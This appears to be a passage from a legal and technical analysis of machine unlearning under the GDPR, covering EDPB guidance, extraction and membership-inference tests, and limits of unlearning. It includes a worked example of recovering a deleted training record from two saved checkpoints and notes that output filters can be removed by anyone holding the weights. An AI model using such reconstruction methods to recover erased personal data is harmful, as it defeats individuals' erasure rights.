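Distance between weights is the measure least relevant to the law. A regulator can't tell from a verification error of 0.5 whether Alice is identifiable. At most, the number could help justify an unlearning method that the model's owner had tested against retraining many times.

Behavioural tests are poor at ruling out influence, but they come closest to the EDPB's question, which is about extraction. If a model is prompted with the first half of Alice's address and produces the second half, that is direct evidence that the model is not anonymous. If the tests extract nothing, the EDPB accepts this only as evidence that the model resists the attacks tested.

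The Hamburg DPA sets membership inference aside because it shows only that data were probably used for training, not that the model stores them, while the EDPB includes it among the attacks that owners might test for. The EDPB's view seems better when membership is itself revealing. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that Alice's record was in the data has learned her diagnosis.

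Records and proofs matter for accountability. The EDPB says a regulator may find a breach of Article 5(2) if it can't confirm from an owner's documentation that the owner took effective measures to make the model anonymous. An owner could be in breach even if nobody has extracted any data from the model. The documents the EDPB hopes to see include the sources of the training data, the safeguards at each stage of the model's life, and reports of who tested it and how. A replayable training record would go well beyond that list and could make the owner's case much stronger, but the opinion doesn't require one.

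If only procedures can be audited, as Thudi and colleagues claim, an audit of training best serves the accountability part of the law. It can support the statement "we retrained without these 12 examples", but supporting "the model holds nothing about Alice" would also require searching for other examples about her and testing the model's outputs.

### Whether unlearning is a reasonable way to comply

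In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that lawyers and policymakers expect too much from unlearning. They separate two goals that the word tends to combine. One is to *remove* the effect of particular training data from a model. The other is to *suppress* certain outputs, whatever their source. Neither goal guarantees the other:

- Retraining without Alice's record removes its effect, but the model may still describe her, because other documents mention her or because it can infer facts about her from what it knows.
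- A filter that blocks her name suppresses many outputs but leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

They add that a model is distinct from its outputs and from what people later do with those outputs. A user can paste Alice's address into a prompt, and the model can use the address even if its training data contained nothing about her. They conclude that unlearning can't be a general-purpose way to control what generative models do.

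The case for unlearning as a compliance measure is that few owners could retrain a large model for every request, and destroying the model over one lawfully obtained record would usually be disproportionate. The EDPB's account of what regulators may order repeatedly refers to proportionality and lists technical and financial feasibility among the factors to weigh. An owner that deletes the source data, applies a tested unlearning method, filters outputs and leaves the examples out of its next model has done considerably more than one that only deletes the source data.

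This argument fits well where unlearning is a voluntary safeguard that supports a claim of legitimate interest. It fits less well where Article 17 applies in full and the model contains the person's data, because the article's exceptions do not mention effort. A regulator could still choose a mild remedy without finding that the owner complied.

Cooper and colleagues' objection is strongest against an owner that treats unlearning as sufficient, and weaker against one that combines it with other measures and describes the result accurately. In the experiments described in the previous section, forgotten knowledge often returned after a little further training, so a later test may refute an owner's claim that approximate unlearning is erasure.

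### When the audit record holds the data to be erased

A training record detailed enough to audit or reverse a run can contain the data that the owner has to erase. That data can remain in the stored examples, the gradients and old checkpoints.

Add a constant term to the one-weight model, so that it predicts $wx + c$, and start with both numbers at zero. The step on Alice's record ($x = 1, y = 2$), with a learning rate of 0.5, moves both from 0 to 1. Suppose that the owner erases her record but keeps the checkpoints from before and after that step. Dividing the changes by $-0.5$ gives the two gradients:

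$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (wx + c - y)\,x = -2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = wx + c - y = -2$$

At $w = c = 0$, the second equation gives $y = 2$, and dividing the first by the second gives $x = 1$, so two checkpoints and the learning rate are enough to recover the whole record.

A larger minibatch doesn't fully protect Alice. The change between checkpoints then reflects an average over many examples, but the owner still has all the others and can compute their gradients at the earlier checkpoint and subtract them, leaving hers. Rounding blurs the result, and optimizers such as Adam complicate the calculation. Still, Suliman and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks the gradient of a single example determines the example. The updates logged for amnesiac unlearning and the vectors that Qiao and colleagues compute for each example raise the same concern. Under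 the EDPB's reasoning, such data could still be personal even though they are encoded as numbers.

A redacted store, such as the one Abdullah X's replay reads from, therefore solves only part of the problem. The owner also has to destroy the later checkpoints and any logged updates that involved the deleted example.

Identifiers are harder to give up, because the model's owner needs to know which slots to leave empty in the replay and, if it collects data from the web again, needs some way to recognise what it must not take back. The law seems to allow a small list for these purposes. California lets a business keep a confidential record of deletion requests, and the EDPB expects organisations that can't edit a back-up to keep track of erasure requests and apply those requests if they restore the back-up.

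Such a list can store hashes instead of the data, but the hashes may not be anonymous. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and an ordinary graphics card can hash them all in under a minute to find a match. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing prevents this. If the owner then gives Alice that value and deletes its own copy, she can still check the list, but the owner can no longer test guesses against it. Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol could work this way. *zkUnlearner* is much harder to reconcile with a duty to erase the deleted record, because it needs that record as an input to every later proof.

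An index linking names to training examples would make it easier to find a person's examples and delete them reliably, but it would also be a sensitive database. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require a controller to keep identifying information just to comply with the regulation, and recital 64, part of the explanatory preamble, advises against keeping personal data solely to answer possible requests. An owner would therefore have difficulty justifying a permanent archive of everyone's examples on the grounds that someone might request a deletion.

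The owner might instead be able to rely on one of Article 17's exceptions. The duty to demonstrate compliance is a legal obligation, but Article 5(2) does not require the proof to include the data, and an owner who kept everything as evidence of deletion would defeat the purpose of the right. The exception for legal claims is more promising once there is an actual dispute, and courts sometimes order parties to keep data. In May 2025 a US judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. That duty lasted until September.

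A time limit on keeping the old record may be the most workable compromise. The owner would lock the record when a request arrives, replay the run without the example, let an auditor compare the two, and then destroy the old data, updates and checkpoints. Article 18 of the GDPR provides for restricting the use of data in some situations, and the EDPB suggests doing this while a controller is deciding on a request. One controller in the erasure survey moved data to a separate system that employees couldn't access and erased it a month later, which the EDPB calls an interesting solution.

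The length of the window is uncertain. A controller normally has one month to respond to a request, with up to two more if needed, and the EDPB has yet to explain what "without undue delay" means even for ordinary back-ups. Processing requests in monthly batches might fit within these limits, but a replay that takes longer than the window would not. Once the window closes, nobody can repeat the audit. If Alice complains a year later, the available evidence will be the auditor's signed report, the hashes published beforehand and the record of the new run.
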